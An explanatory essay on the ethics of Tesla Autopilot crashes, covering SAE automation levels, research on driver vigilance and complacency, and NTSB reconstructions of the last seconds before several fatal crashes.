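# Ethical questions in the Tesla Autopilot crashes: late human intervention and the limits of driver attention

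## What Autopilot does and what it asks of the driver

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that Tesla introduced in 2015. While it is on, the car steers within its lane and controls its own speed. The driver must keep watching the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. Tesla included Autopilot on every new car for nearly seven years, until January 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

Teslas on Autopilot drove into crossing trucks, parked fire engines, highway barriers and pedestrians. Often the hazard was in plain view for seconds, but neither the car nor the driver reacted in time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set many aside as unclear, unrelated or another driver's fault. Even so, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the summary of that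 investigation, describes "a trend of avoidable crashes" involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen. These crashes raise the ethical questions of what anyone can fairly expect of a driver who has to supervise Autopilot, and what Tesla, which designed that role, owes to the driver and everyone else on the road.

### The SAE levels

Engineers, regulators and courts describe such systems with a scale from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels by how the car and the human share the driving.

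| Level | SAE's name | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drives, with sustained help in either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Supervises constantly while the system steers and controls speed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, within the conditions the maker has set |
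| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, anywhere |

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, just below the main division in the table. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged, including noticing a stopped truck. At Level 2, it controls only steering and speed, and the driver does the rest. SAE (2022) summarizes the driver's role in a chart: "You must constantly supervise these support features."

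A Level 2 car may detect many hazards and brake for them, but its level depends on who is responsible for catching all of them. If the maker cannot promise that the system will do so, that responsibility stays with the driver. SAE states explicitly that these roles come from the system's design and need not match what anyone actually does. In its example, a driver using cruise control who stops watching the road "still has the role of driver" while neglecting it. The levels define who is supposed to be watching, but they were never meant to establish whether that is a reasonable demand. A car can meet the definition of Level 2 without doing anything to make supervision easier.

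### Four separate functions

A Tesla has at least four functions that are relevant to a crash, and they work by different rules, though people often speak of Autopilot as a single system that either detects an obstacle or doesn't.

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) and Autosteer, and NHTSA defines it the same way. TACC keeps the speed the driver sets and slows the car to hold a chosen distance from the vehicle ahead. Autosteer keeps the car centred in its lane, using cameras to find lane markings, road edges and other vehicles. According to the *Autosteer* chapter of Tesla's current US Model 3 manual, Autosteer works up to 85 mph, is still a beta feature, and runs only with TACC.

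When a crash looks likely, forward collision warning sounds a chime and highlights the vehicle in front in red, but takes no other action. Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, a chapter of the Model S manual, gives its range as up to about 525 feet, which a car at 70 mph covers in roughly five seconds. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the car calculates that it can no longer avoid a collision. Tesla tells owners that it is meant to make the impact less severe, and that they should never depend on it to prevent a collision. It does not brake, or stops braking, if the driver accelerates hard or turns the wheel sharply.

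The warning and the emergency braking are on by default, even when Autopilot is off. SAE leaves both off its scale because they step in only for a moment. In the lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, Tesla counted both functions as part of Autosteer, but the plaintiffs did not, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

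Even with all four functions running, the car may not stop for a large stationary object. The best explanation on record comes from Ford. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US crash investigator, examined two fatal crashes of Fords in partial automation. In the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford explains that above 65 mph its cruise control deliberately does not slow for vehicles its sensors have never registered as moving. At long range, those sensors can register a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment as a stopped car, and braking hard for an overpass endangers whoever is behind. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at highway speed in the dark. Ford's sensors differ from Tesla's, so the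 65 mph figure does not necessarily apply to Autopilot. But all such systems trade off missed obstacles against false alarms, and at Level 2 the maker can tolerate some misses because there is a driver to catch them.

The driver can also switch off some of this protection by accident. When Autosteer is on, a Tesla will not brake for obstacles it has detected while the driver is pressing the accelerator to go faster than the system allows. Autosteer can warn the driver about red lights and stop signs, but stopping for them automatically requires a separate feature that not all cars have.

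### What the driver must do

Before first using Autosteer, a driver must enable it on the touchscreen and accept a pop-up notice. Each time it engages, a chime sounds and the screen briefly shows a reminder to pay attention and be ready to take over. The manual's instructions include "Keep your hands on the steering wheel at all times." The driver must also monitor the road and other road users, leave handheld devices alone, and be prepared to act immediately. If the system detects that it cannot steer, the screen displays "Take over immediately", and the driver must do so.

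A takeover is the driver's return to steering or braking. The driver must take over whenever safety requires it, whether or not the car has displayed that message or given any other sign of trouble. A car that has failed to detect a truck, for example, cannot warn the driver about it.

Tesla also makes drivers responsible for learning the system's limitations. It lists conditions that can make its collision-avoidance features fail, then adds that the list is not exhaustive, that the features may fail "for many other reasons", and that drivers are responsible for avoiding collisions. This is honest engineering, but it means that no driver can learn every limitation by studying, because Tesla has not described some of the failures drivers must watch for.

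Tesla uses a driver monitoring system to estimate whether the driver is paying attention. The system checks for slight force on the steering wheel and, in some cars, uses a cabin camera. A driver who ignores repeated warnings gets a "strikeout", which shuts Autosteer off for the rest of the trip.

The parties in the Key Largo case agreed that the operator of a Level 2 car is legally responsible for what the car does and must obey every traffic law.

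In an ordinary car, the driver is responsible for avoiding a crash and also does the work of driving. Autopilot takes over most of that work and leaves the driver to watch for failures that may be weeks apart and correct each one within seconds, possibly without warning. The driver is still held responsible for every crash as if they had been steering all along, which is the central ethical problem in the Autopilot crashes.

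There is a respectable case that nothing is wrong here because drivers consent to the arrangement, but consent carries less weight if people cannot do the job reliably. Drivers choose to switch Autopilot on, accept the notice, and can turn the system off by tapping the brake. Ordinary cruise control has also relieved drivers of part of the work for decades without anyone concluding that they should be less responsible. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* proposes a minimum condition for what can be asked of drivers: any need to intervene must leave them enough time to perceive the situation and begin to respond. That takes a fraction of a second at best, and it can take tens of seconds when the situation requires thought. When Tesla recalled Autopilot in December 2023, the company itself concluded that in certain circumstances the system's controls "may be insufficient" for a product that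 needs constant human supervision. The consent argument also doesn't apply to people outside the car, who accepted no notice.

### Full Self-Driving and the robotaxis

Tesla sells a more capable system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. While Autopilot follows a lane, FSD follows a route on city and residential streets as well as highways, turning, stopping where it should, and handling intersections and roundabouts. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the company's page for buyers, states that FSD does not make the car autonomous or replace the driver. FSD is therefore still Level 2, and the driver has the same duty as with Autopilot but must watch for many more kinds of mistake. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, from Tesla's Model S manual, warns that the car can suddenly swerve even when conditions look normal and straightforward.

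A robotaxi has no supervising driver, and Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over. The Cybercab has carried passengers in a limited service in Austin, Texas, since September 2026, and Tesla put it on sale to the public in November, according to *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026). When such a car crashes, the maker cannot blame an inattentive driver. FSD is in an awkward position by comparison, because it does nearly everything a robotaxi does while the human keeps all of the responsibility.

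### What Tesla sells now

Tesla no longer offers Autopilot in new American cars. On 22 January 2026 it stopped including Autosteer as standard equipment in the United States and Canada, CBT News reported, and new cars there now come with TACC alone. Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States* confirms the change. Buyers who want the car to steer have to take FSD, at $99 a month. Tesla's *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* page for the United Arab Emirates still lists Autopilot as standard on every new car. Tesla has kept the FSD name in America, but in Europe it has renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" after German objections, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

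Judging by sales figures, dropping Autopilot has not reduced the number of people supervising a Tesla's driving. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that three quarters of the cars Tesla delivered in North America in the third quarter of 2026 included FSD, up from 55% the previous quarter. Tesla counts 1.74 million FSD users worldwide, including those who bought it outright. It hopes to offer owners an unsupervised version by the summer of 2027, in approved areas and only on its newest hardware.

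The older cars are still on the road, and the number with Autopilot is uncertain. The closest available count comes from the 2023 recall, which covered about two million cars in the United States and applied to every Tesla model equipped with any version of the system. That figure includes cars since scrapped but excludes those Tesla sold in the following two years and all those it sold abroad, so the worldwide total is probably well above two million.

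### The two federal agencies

NHTSA and the NTSB both investigate Autopilot crashes, but their powers are very different. NHTSA writes vehicle safety standards, collects crash reports from manufacturers, investigates suspected defects and can compel a recall. American makers certify their own cars, so the agency generally acts on a design after it is on the road. In the Autopilot investigation, Tesla filed the recall itself after discussions with NHTSA, so the agency didn't have to order one.

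The NTSB reconstructs selected crashes in detail and determines a probable cause. It can recommend changes but cannot order anyone to make them. Its March 2026 report on two Ford crashes is typical. Investigators traced both crashes to drivers who had relied too much on the automation, one of whom was also impaired by alcohol. They also faulted Ford's driver monitoring and recommended that NHTSA require better monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. They had to repeat an earlier recommendation to NHTSA on detecting drunk drivers. A probable cause is not a legal verdict, and federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of civil trials for damages.

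### Main crashes and cases

- **7 May 2016, Williston, Florida:** a Model S on Autopilot hits a truck crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver dies.
- **23 March 2018, Mountain View, California:** a Model X on Autopilot steers into a highway barrier, and its driver dies.
- **1 March 2019, Delray Beach, Florida:** a Model 3 on Autopilot runs under a crossing truck, and its driver dies.
- **25 April 2019, Key Largo, Florida:** a Model S runs a stop sign and hits a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.
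- **29 December 2019, Gardena, California:** a Model S on Autopilot runs a red light and kills two people in another car; prosecutors later charge its driver with manslaughter.
- **August 2021:** NHTSA opens its investigation, prompted by Teslas hitting vehicles at emergency scenes.
- **July 2023, Warrenton, Virginia:** a Model Y strikes the side of a turning tractor-trailer in a fatal crash.
- **12 December 2023:** Tesla files the Autopilot recall.
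- **August 2025:** a federal jury in Miami finds Tesla partly responsible for the Key Largo crash, in *Benavides v. Tesla*.
- **October 2026:** Tesla's data show driver assistance engaged in a car that crossed a median on Route 55 and killed a man, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*.

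## Why people who supervise a car stop watching the road

A driver using Autopilot has to watch a machine that nearly always works and take over when it fails. Plant operators and airline pilots had that kind of job long before car owners did, and by the early 1980s psychologists had good reasons to expect people to do it badly. People find it hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens. Each uneventful hour also gives them more reason to trust the machine, and when they trust it, their attention drifts to a phone or a daydream.

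### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks include noticing that the machine has gone wrong and taking over from it, both of which are hard to do well.

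Laboratory studies of vigilance had already shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults by watching, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Someone must then notice when the alarm fails, and they will be no better at noticing that than the original faults. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

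Autopilot's "Take over immediately" message is an alarm of this kind, and it fails in the same way when the car misses a hazard.

Bainbridge also pointed out that skills fade without practice, so the person who takes over in an emergency may be rustier than someone who had been in control all along. The job that remains is "very boring but very responsible". The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice, but Tesla's drivers only have to accept a pop-up notice.

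The half-hour limit does not apply directly to driving, because a motorway's bends and traffic give a driver more to look at than a control panel does. But a supervising driver has to detect the car's mistakes, and these can be as rare as any fault in a chemical plant. A driver can look at the road for an hour without once checking whether the car is handling it properly.

### How trust becomes complacency

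Psychologists call it complacency when people monitor a machine too little because it has been working well. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the first experimental evidence of its effects in 1993. Their volunteers ran a simple flight simulation in half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching the missed malfunctions than those whose routine alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes.

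When the volunteers had nothing to do but monitor, they did it very well, however reliable the automation was. So in the first experiment they still had attention to give, but they gave it to the steering and the fuel, which seemed to need it more. This seems to conflict with Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch for long, although half-hour sessions are too short to test that claim properly. For drivers, the result suggests that competing tasks, which are plentiful in a car, cause much of the failure to monitor.

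Moving attention away from a reliable machine is also fairly sensible. People do it with lifts and thermostats, nearly always without trouble. In 1997 Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and leaving it off when it would help "disuse". They called it "abuse" when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance.

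### Eighty uneventful hours

Suppose a system makes one mistake that the driver must correct every 5,000 miles. That number is an assumption to make the arithmetic concrete, and nobody should read it as Autopilot's error rate. For a realistic highway speed, take the 62.1 mph that Volvo drivers averaged in a field trial by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), *Rinse and repeat*. Then

$$\frac{5{,}000 \text{ miles}}{62.1 \text{ mph}} \approx 80.5 \text{ hours}.$$

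Someone who spends an hour a day on the highway, five days a week, would go about 16 weeks between mistakes.

The same driver learns very little from looking away. The car covers about a mile in a minute, so the chance that a given minute contains the mistake is roughly 1 in 4,800. A commuter who ignores the road for ten separate minutes every working day could expect to do so for almost two years before one of those minutes coincided with an error. Until then, looking away would seem harmless. A million such cars would produce about a million errors by the time each had driven 5,000 miles. Their maker can learn from those errors how dangerous inattention is, while most individual drivers cannot learn this from their own driving.

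Supervising a car is busier in heavy traffic. The American motoring organization AAA (2025) tested partial automation in these conditions and recorded a notable event every 3.2 miles, or about every nine minutes. Drivers had to intervene in 85% of these events. The most common problem was that the system responded poorly when another car cut in. These interruptions probably keep drivers alert, and they make drivers good at handling cut-ins, but they provide no practice with a truck crossing the highway.

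A more reliable system can therefore make the driver a worse supervisor, though this doesn't necessarily make the car more dangerous. The rate of uncorrected errors is the rate of errors multiplied by the chance that the driver misses one, so a system that errs half as often is safer as long as the driver becomes less than twice as likely to miss an error.

Rare failures are also very hard to study in a laboratory. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 drivers in a simulator each faced eight silent failures in about 14 minutes of automated driving, after a warning that the system might cause collisions. This design suited the researchers' aim of measuring how much control drivers felt they had, but it cannot show how the same people would behave after 80 hours without a failure.

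### What cameras inside cars have recorded

Researchers have put cameras in ordinary cars to watch how people use them. Some of the most direct evidence on Autopilot comes from the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analysed where drivers looked around 290 occasions on which they switched Autopilot off during normal highway driving. Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on. They made fewer off-road glances that help with driving, and their most frequent and longest off-road glances were down or to the centre screen for reasons unrelated to driving. Of these glances, 22% lasted more than two seconds, and a car at 70 mph travels about 205 feet in two seconds. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for noticeably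 longer between glances away.

These were calm, voluntary disengagements, which limits what one can infer. Drivers often turn Autopilot off because they are about to make a manoeuvre, such as leaving the highway, for which they would check the road and mirrors more anyway. The manoeuvre may therefore account for some of the difference between the two modes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, worked with the AgeLab to study whether drivers' behaviour changes with experience. In the first trial, ten volunteers spent four weeks driving a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system similar to Autopilot. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) reported in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* that the longer drivers used the system, the more likely they were to handle electronics or take both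 hands off the wheel. In a correction to its article on the trial, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS put the increases at more than threefold for signs of disengagement and 17-fold for taking both hands off the wheel.

The second figure needs care. In Reagan and colleagues' 2024 tables, a ratio of about 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the last two weeks. Compared with the same drivers' first two weeks on Pilot Assist, the odds of hands-off driving rose about tenfold, with hands-off time going from 0.5% to 6.2%.

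The 2024 paper added two more groups, bringing the total to 29 drivers. Analysts coded the video for every moment when a driver was handling a phone, the car's controls, food or another object. The table gives the share of highway time each group spent this way and the hours of Pilot Assist driving each figure is based on.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
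|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% (1.6 hours) | 18.8% (1.0 hour) |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% (2.4 hours) | 24.7% (0.6 hours) |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% (18.0 hours) | 33.7% (7.9 hours) |

Drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and more distracted by the end. This looks like growing complacency, but the later figures come from an hour or less of driving by a whole group. Group C used the system far more, and its drivers were busy with other things about a third of the time from the start. Their training also emphasized the system's benefits, whereas the earlier groups had heard more about its limits, and Volvo had changed the software in between. Even in group C, individual drivers differed so much that the gap in overall distraction between Pilot Assist and manual driving was statistically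 significant only in the first two weeks. The trial supports the claim that people attend less with partial automation, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly that happens.

Tesla drivers also became less attentive over time in a month-long study. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot in a 2020 Model 3. The researchers examined video from just before, during and after the car's attention reminders. Over the weeks, drivers in these clips spent more time looking off the road and doing other things, even though they responded to the reminders faster. When a reminder went no further than its first stage, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. Because every clip surrounds a reminder,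 the footage overrepresents lapses in attention. The drivers also varied widely. One accounted for 12 of the 16 strikeouts, and ten had none.

### Evidence that drivers do better than this

Many people text while driving cars with no automation. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) cite a large naturalistic study that found observable distraction in 52% of normal driving. A video of an Autopilot user holding a phone is therefore little evidence that Autopilot caused the distraction, unless we know what the same person would have done on the same road without it.

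Most field studies cannot show whether partial automation itself makes drivers more distracted, because drivers choose when to switch it on. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, found that people spent more of their time on other tasks when partial automation was active than when it was available but off. But if people use automation mainly on dull stretches of highway, they might have been just as distracted there without it.

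Cooper and colleagues separated the effects of automation from drivers' choices about when to use it. They lent cars with partial automation to 30 commuters in Utah for six to eight weeks, 14 of whom drove Teslas, and told them not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. Drivers yawned and fidgeted more with automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually, but no more than on the days when they had to drive manually. Apparently boredom led people to use the automation, and the automation did not make them more tired. Of the distractions the team coded, only listening to the radio increased with automation.

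This is the best-designed study with optimistic findings, and it weakens any simple comparison between driving with automation on and off. It doesn't overturn the glance data, because the team counted yawns, fidgeting and tasks such as texting, and would have missed a driver gazing vacantly at a field. Among the drivers who got attention warnings, the warnings also became more frequent over the weeks, which the researchers took as a sign that people were relaxing. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) summarized a road experiment with a similar result. Partial automation initially raised drivers' mental workload, perhaps because they were watching it closely, but the effect appeared to lessen with practice.

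Some owners insist that they pay more attention with Autopilot on, as InsideEVs noted in its coverage of the MIT research. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, offer some support for this claim. They interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and FSD (then called FSD Beta), and many said they switched the system off early because they expected it to fail or didn't trust it on that road. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a recent rereading of Bainbridge, argues that this kind of human adaptability is indispensable and that engineers too often treat it as a flaw. But some of the drivers interviewed were complacent, including some who tricked the steering sensor or slept. Nordhoff and De Winter also recruited through Tesla forums and social media. Their sample was 91% male and 30% engineers, and people who volunteer to discuss Autopilot for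 research are likely to be unusually interested in how it works.

*Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, an early study of Autopilot by Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018), found two fairly distinct groups of drivers, those who mostly kept their hands on the wheel and those who mostly kept them off. Where drivers looked had no relation to whether they were holding the wheel. An average across all these drivers may therefore describe few of them.

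Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the matter. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety pointed out in *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) that earlier studies relied mostly on the first versions of these systems, sometimes with drivers new to the car. That could bias the results in either direction, since long-time owners have had more time to learn the system's weaknesses, but also more time to stop worrying about them. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* reports that participants had their eyes off the road about 20% of the time, with no significant rise over five drives, though that is a short time for drivers to become complacent.

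The largest new collection, in Wang and Zhou's *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. In 65.6% of the takeovers they reviewed that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. This shows people intervening without waiting for the system to switch off, but pressing the brake commonly switches such a system off, so the order of events is partly mechanical. Enthusiasts contributed some of the drives, and a dataset of takeovers omits every time a driver should have taken over and didn't.

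Partial automation probably reduces attention in many drivers, though the amount varies widely from person to person. The evidence falls well short of showing that everyone who uses Autopilot soon stops watching the road.

### Whose lapse is it?

Many moral philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If continuous supervision were beyond human ability, blaming a driver for failing at it would be as unfair as blaming someone for not holding their breath for an hour. The research doesn't quite establish that supervision is beyond human ability. Bainbridge used the word "impossible" about people monitoring for rare faults on displays where little happens, and the field studies recorded what drivers did, which may be less than they could have done.

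A driver who can look at the road at any given moment can't necessarily do so at every moment for 80 hours, and the driver doesn't know when an error will come. Someone who is attentive 98% of the time will still miss about one in fifty errors that occur at random, and the crash report will describe only the lapse.

Drivers who choose to do something else are easier to judge than drivers whose minds wander. People don't decide to let their minds wander, and they often don't notice when it happens. Picking up a phone is deliberate, drivers know they shouldn't do it, and leaving it alone takes no exceptional concentration. Most of the misbehaviour that cameras have recorded is deliberate, partly because cameras can record phone use but not mind-wandering. The on-road evidence is therefore strongest for conduct that drivers could have avoided, while the evidence for mind-wandering, their best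 excuse, still comes largely from laboratory work.

Even when a driver is distracted by a phone, the driver may not be the only one at fault. George and colleagues describe systems that require drivers to stay attentive and accountable but whose design undermines the capacities they need to do so. The car itself can also distract the driver. In one of the two fatal Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated, the driver had been searching for navigation information on the car's screen, according to *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, 2026).

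Bainbridge held that if a process can fail within seconds and without warning, it must have a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, engineers should not build the process. A car approaching an undetected truck at highway speed comes close to this situation, and Autopilot relies on the driver to respond.

The argument that drivers consent by switching Autopilot on is fair to those who notice their attention slipping and carry on, or who decide to answer a text. It is much less fair to a driver who meant to supervise and kept the phone in a pocket, but whose attention drifted after months without any sign that the car needed watching.

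## What crash investigators found about the last seconds

Most lapses of attention end harmlessly and leave no record, but after a crash, investigators can often recover a Tesla's speed, its braking, the force on its steering wheel and the warnings it gave, sometimes to a fraction of a second. They can compare these logs with the layout of the road to work out the hazard visible time, which is the time from when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard until the impact.

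### Four crashes the NTSB reconstructed

The NTSB investigated four Autopilot crashes that happened between 2016 and 2019. Three killed the Tesla's driver, and the fourth, in Culver City, California, injured nobody.

| Crash | Speed at impact | How long the driver could have seen the danger | Last recorded sign of the driver at the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | 74 mph | 7 to 10.4 seconds | 1 minute 51 seconds before impact |
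| Culver City, 2018 | 31 mph | 3 to 4 seconds | 3 minutes 41 seconds |
| Mountain View, 2018 | 71 mph | At least 3.5 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | 69 mph | Roughly 3 seconds or more | Just under 8 seconds |

The data in the last column come mostly from the steering wheel sensor, which can miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel. The visibility figures for Mountain View and Delray Beach are rough estimates based on the sequence of events.

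The Williston crash happened on a clear, dry afternoon with the sun behind the car. A truck coming the other way turned left across the highway, and the Model S went under its trailer, which sheared off the roof. In the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), investigators calculated that the two drivers had a clear line of sight over the last 1,132 feet. At 74 mph, or 108.5 feet per second, that gives

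$$\frac{1{,}132 \text{ ft}}{108.5 \text{ ft/s}} \approx 10.4 \text{ seconds}.$$

This is an upper limit because a witness saw the Tesla come over a rise before the truck began its turn, and a truck waiting in a turn lane is not yet a hazard. In its reconstruction, NHTSA estimated that the driver had at least seven seconds before the crash.

Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, during which the sensor detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The car displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed six of those warnings with a chime. The driver's last recorded action was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. Nobody knows what he was doing after that. Investigators found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, although damage made their examination of two devices inconclusive. He had not taken alcohol or drugs. The car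 gave no collision warning and did not brake, because Tesla had not designed either function to recognize a truck crossing the car's path.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it blamed on his over-reliance on the automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed to that over-reliance by letting him disengage from driving for so long.

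The Culver City driver had less time but was going much more slowly. On 22 January 2018, his Model S was following a large SUV or pickup at about 21 mph. A fire truck stood diagonally across the lane ahead with its emergency lights flashing. Three to four seconds before the crash, the vehicle in front moved over to go around the fire truck. With no vehicle to follow, Autopilot accelerated the car towards the driver's set speed of 80 mph. The collision warning came 0.49 seconds before impact, and the emergency braking never activated.

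The driver told investigators he noticed the other vehicle change lanes but did not see the fire truck. He had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and he told a police officer the radio had distracted him. A witness alongside him thought he was looking down at a phone or other device. He knew the car did not fully drive itself, and he considered Autopilot reliable. He got no reminder to hold the wheel in the last few minutes because Tesla's software at the time allowed ten minutes without one below 25 mph. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) lists Autopilot's design as part of the probable cause, along with the driver's inattention and his use of the system against Tesla's instructions.

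In the Mountain View crash, Autopilot created the danger by steering a Model X toward a concrete barrier at the end of a gore, the paved wedge between a highway and an exit ramp. The car lost track of its lane lines and followed others to the left. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* recounts that about 3.5 seconds before impact, the car was nearly centred in the gore and tracking the painted lines on either side. It then sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph over the last three seconds, according to the preliminary findings quoted in Carrushome's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Model X crash*. There was no collision warning or emergency braking, and the driver did not brake or steer.

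The driver had probably been playing a game on his phone. The barrier had been in view for longer than 3.5 seconds, but a barrier beside the road is no threat to a car that stays in its lane, so even an attentive driver would have had only the time after the car began to stray to react. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as Autopilot steering into the gore because of the system's limitations, together with the driver's failure to respond due to distraction and over-reliance on Autopilot. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. A crash cushion in front of the barrier might have reduced the impact, but an earlier collision had wrecked it and the state had not repaired it.

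The Delray Beach crash was very similar to the one in Williston. A truck slowed at a stop sign without stopping and crossed the highway at about 11 mph, and the Model 3 ran under its trailer without braking. The car hit just behind the trailer's midpoint. If the trailer was 53 feet long, a common length, about 45 feet of truck had already passed in front of the car, which would have taken nearly three seconds at the truck's speed. The driver could probably have seen the truck approaching before it entered the car's path.

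Claims Journal (2019) reported that he had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds before the crash, and that the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for just under eight of those seconds. Ten seconds is too short for the gradual loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described. Perhaps he trusted Autopilot because of earlier trips, or switched it on so that he could do something else. In the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, investigators again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's over-reliance on Autopilot. They also faulted Tesla for letting the driver disengage from driving and for not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA for not developing a way to check that manufacturers build in such limits.

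### How NHTSA and the NTSB disagreed about Williston

NHTSA closed its own inquiry into the Williston crash in January 2017 without seeking a recall. Its report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), identified no defect in Autopilot or the emergency braking. The agency had asked a dozen car makers about their emergency braking, and none of those that replied had designed it to handle crossing traffic. Tesla's system had therefore worked as designed, which required the driver's full attention.

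The agency did not blame only the driver. It called distractions longer than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable". In a footnote, it accepted that people do not always read manuals, so manufacturers must "design with the inattentive driver in mind". In another footnote, it cited a court ruling that a vehicle can be defective if it is unsafe under ordinary, foreseeable misuse.

These statements seem to conflict with NHTSA's decision to close the case. The agency reconciled the two by looking at how Tesla had developed Autopilot. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep, and had tested safeguards. NHTSA judged that those safeguards dealt with the unreasonable risk, and noted that Tesla had since added the strikeout. It also said that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed.

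Eight months later, the NTSB criticized the main safeguard, the steering wheel sensor, much more harshly, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. By August 2019, all of them except Tesla had replied.

The agencies largely agreed about what had happened in the last seconds. They disagreed about whether a manufacturer that foresees inattention only has to provide a safeguard or has to provide one that works. The NTSB took the second view and had the better argument, because one driver had touched the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes, which was evidence that the safeguard did not work.

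Most of the other crashes NHTSA reviewed in 2017 had developed in less than three or four seconds, which leaves even a good driver little time to react. This gave NHTSA reason to think Williston was exceptional, but its next investigation found many more crashes like it.

### Emergency scenes

That investigation began in August 2021, after eleven Teslas had struck vehicles at emergency scenes in three and a half years. Most of the crashes happened after dark, but the scenes were conspicuous. NHTSA (2021) listed flashing lights, flares, road cones and an illuminated arrow board among the measures in place.

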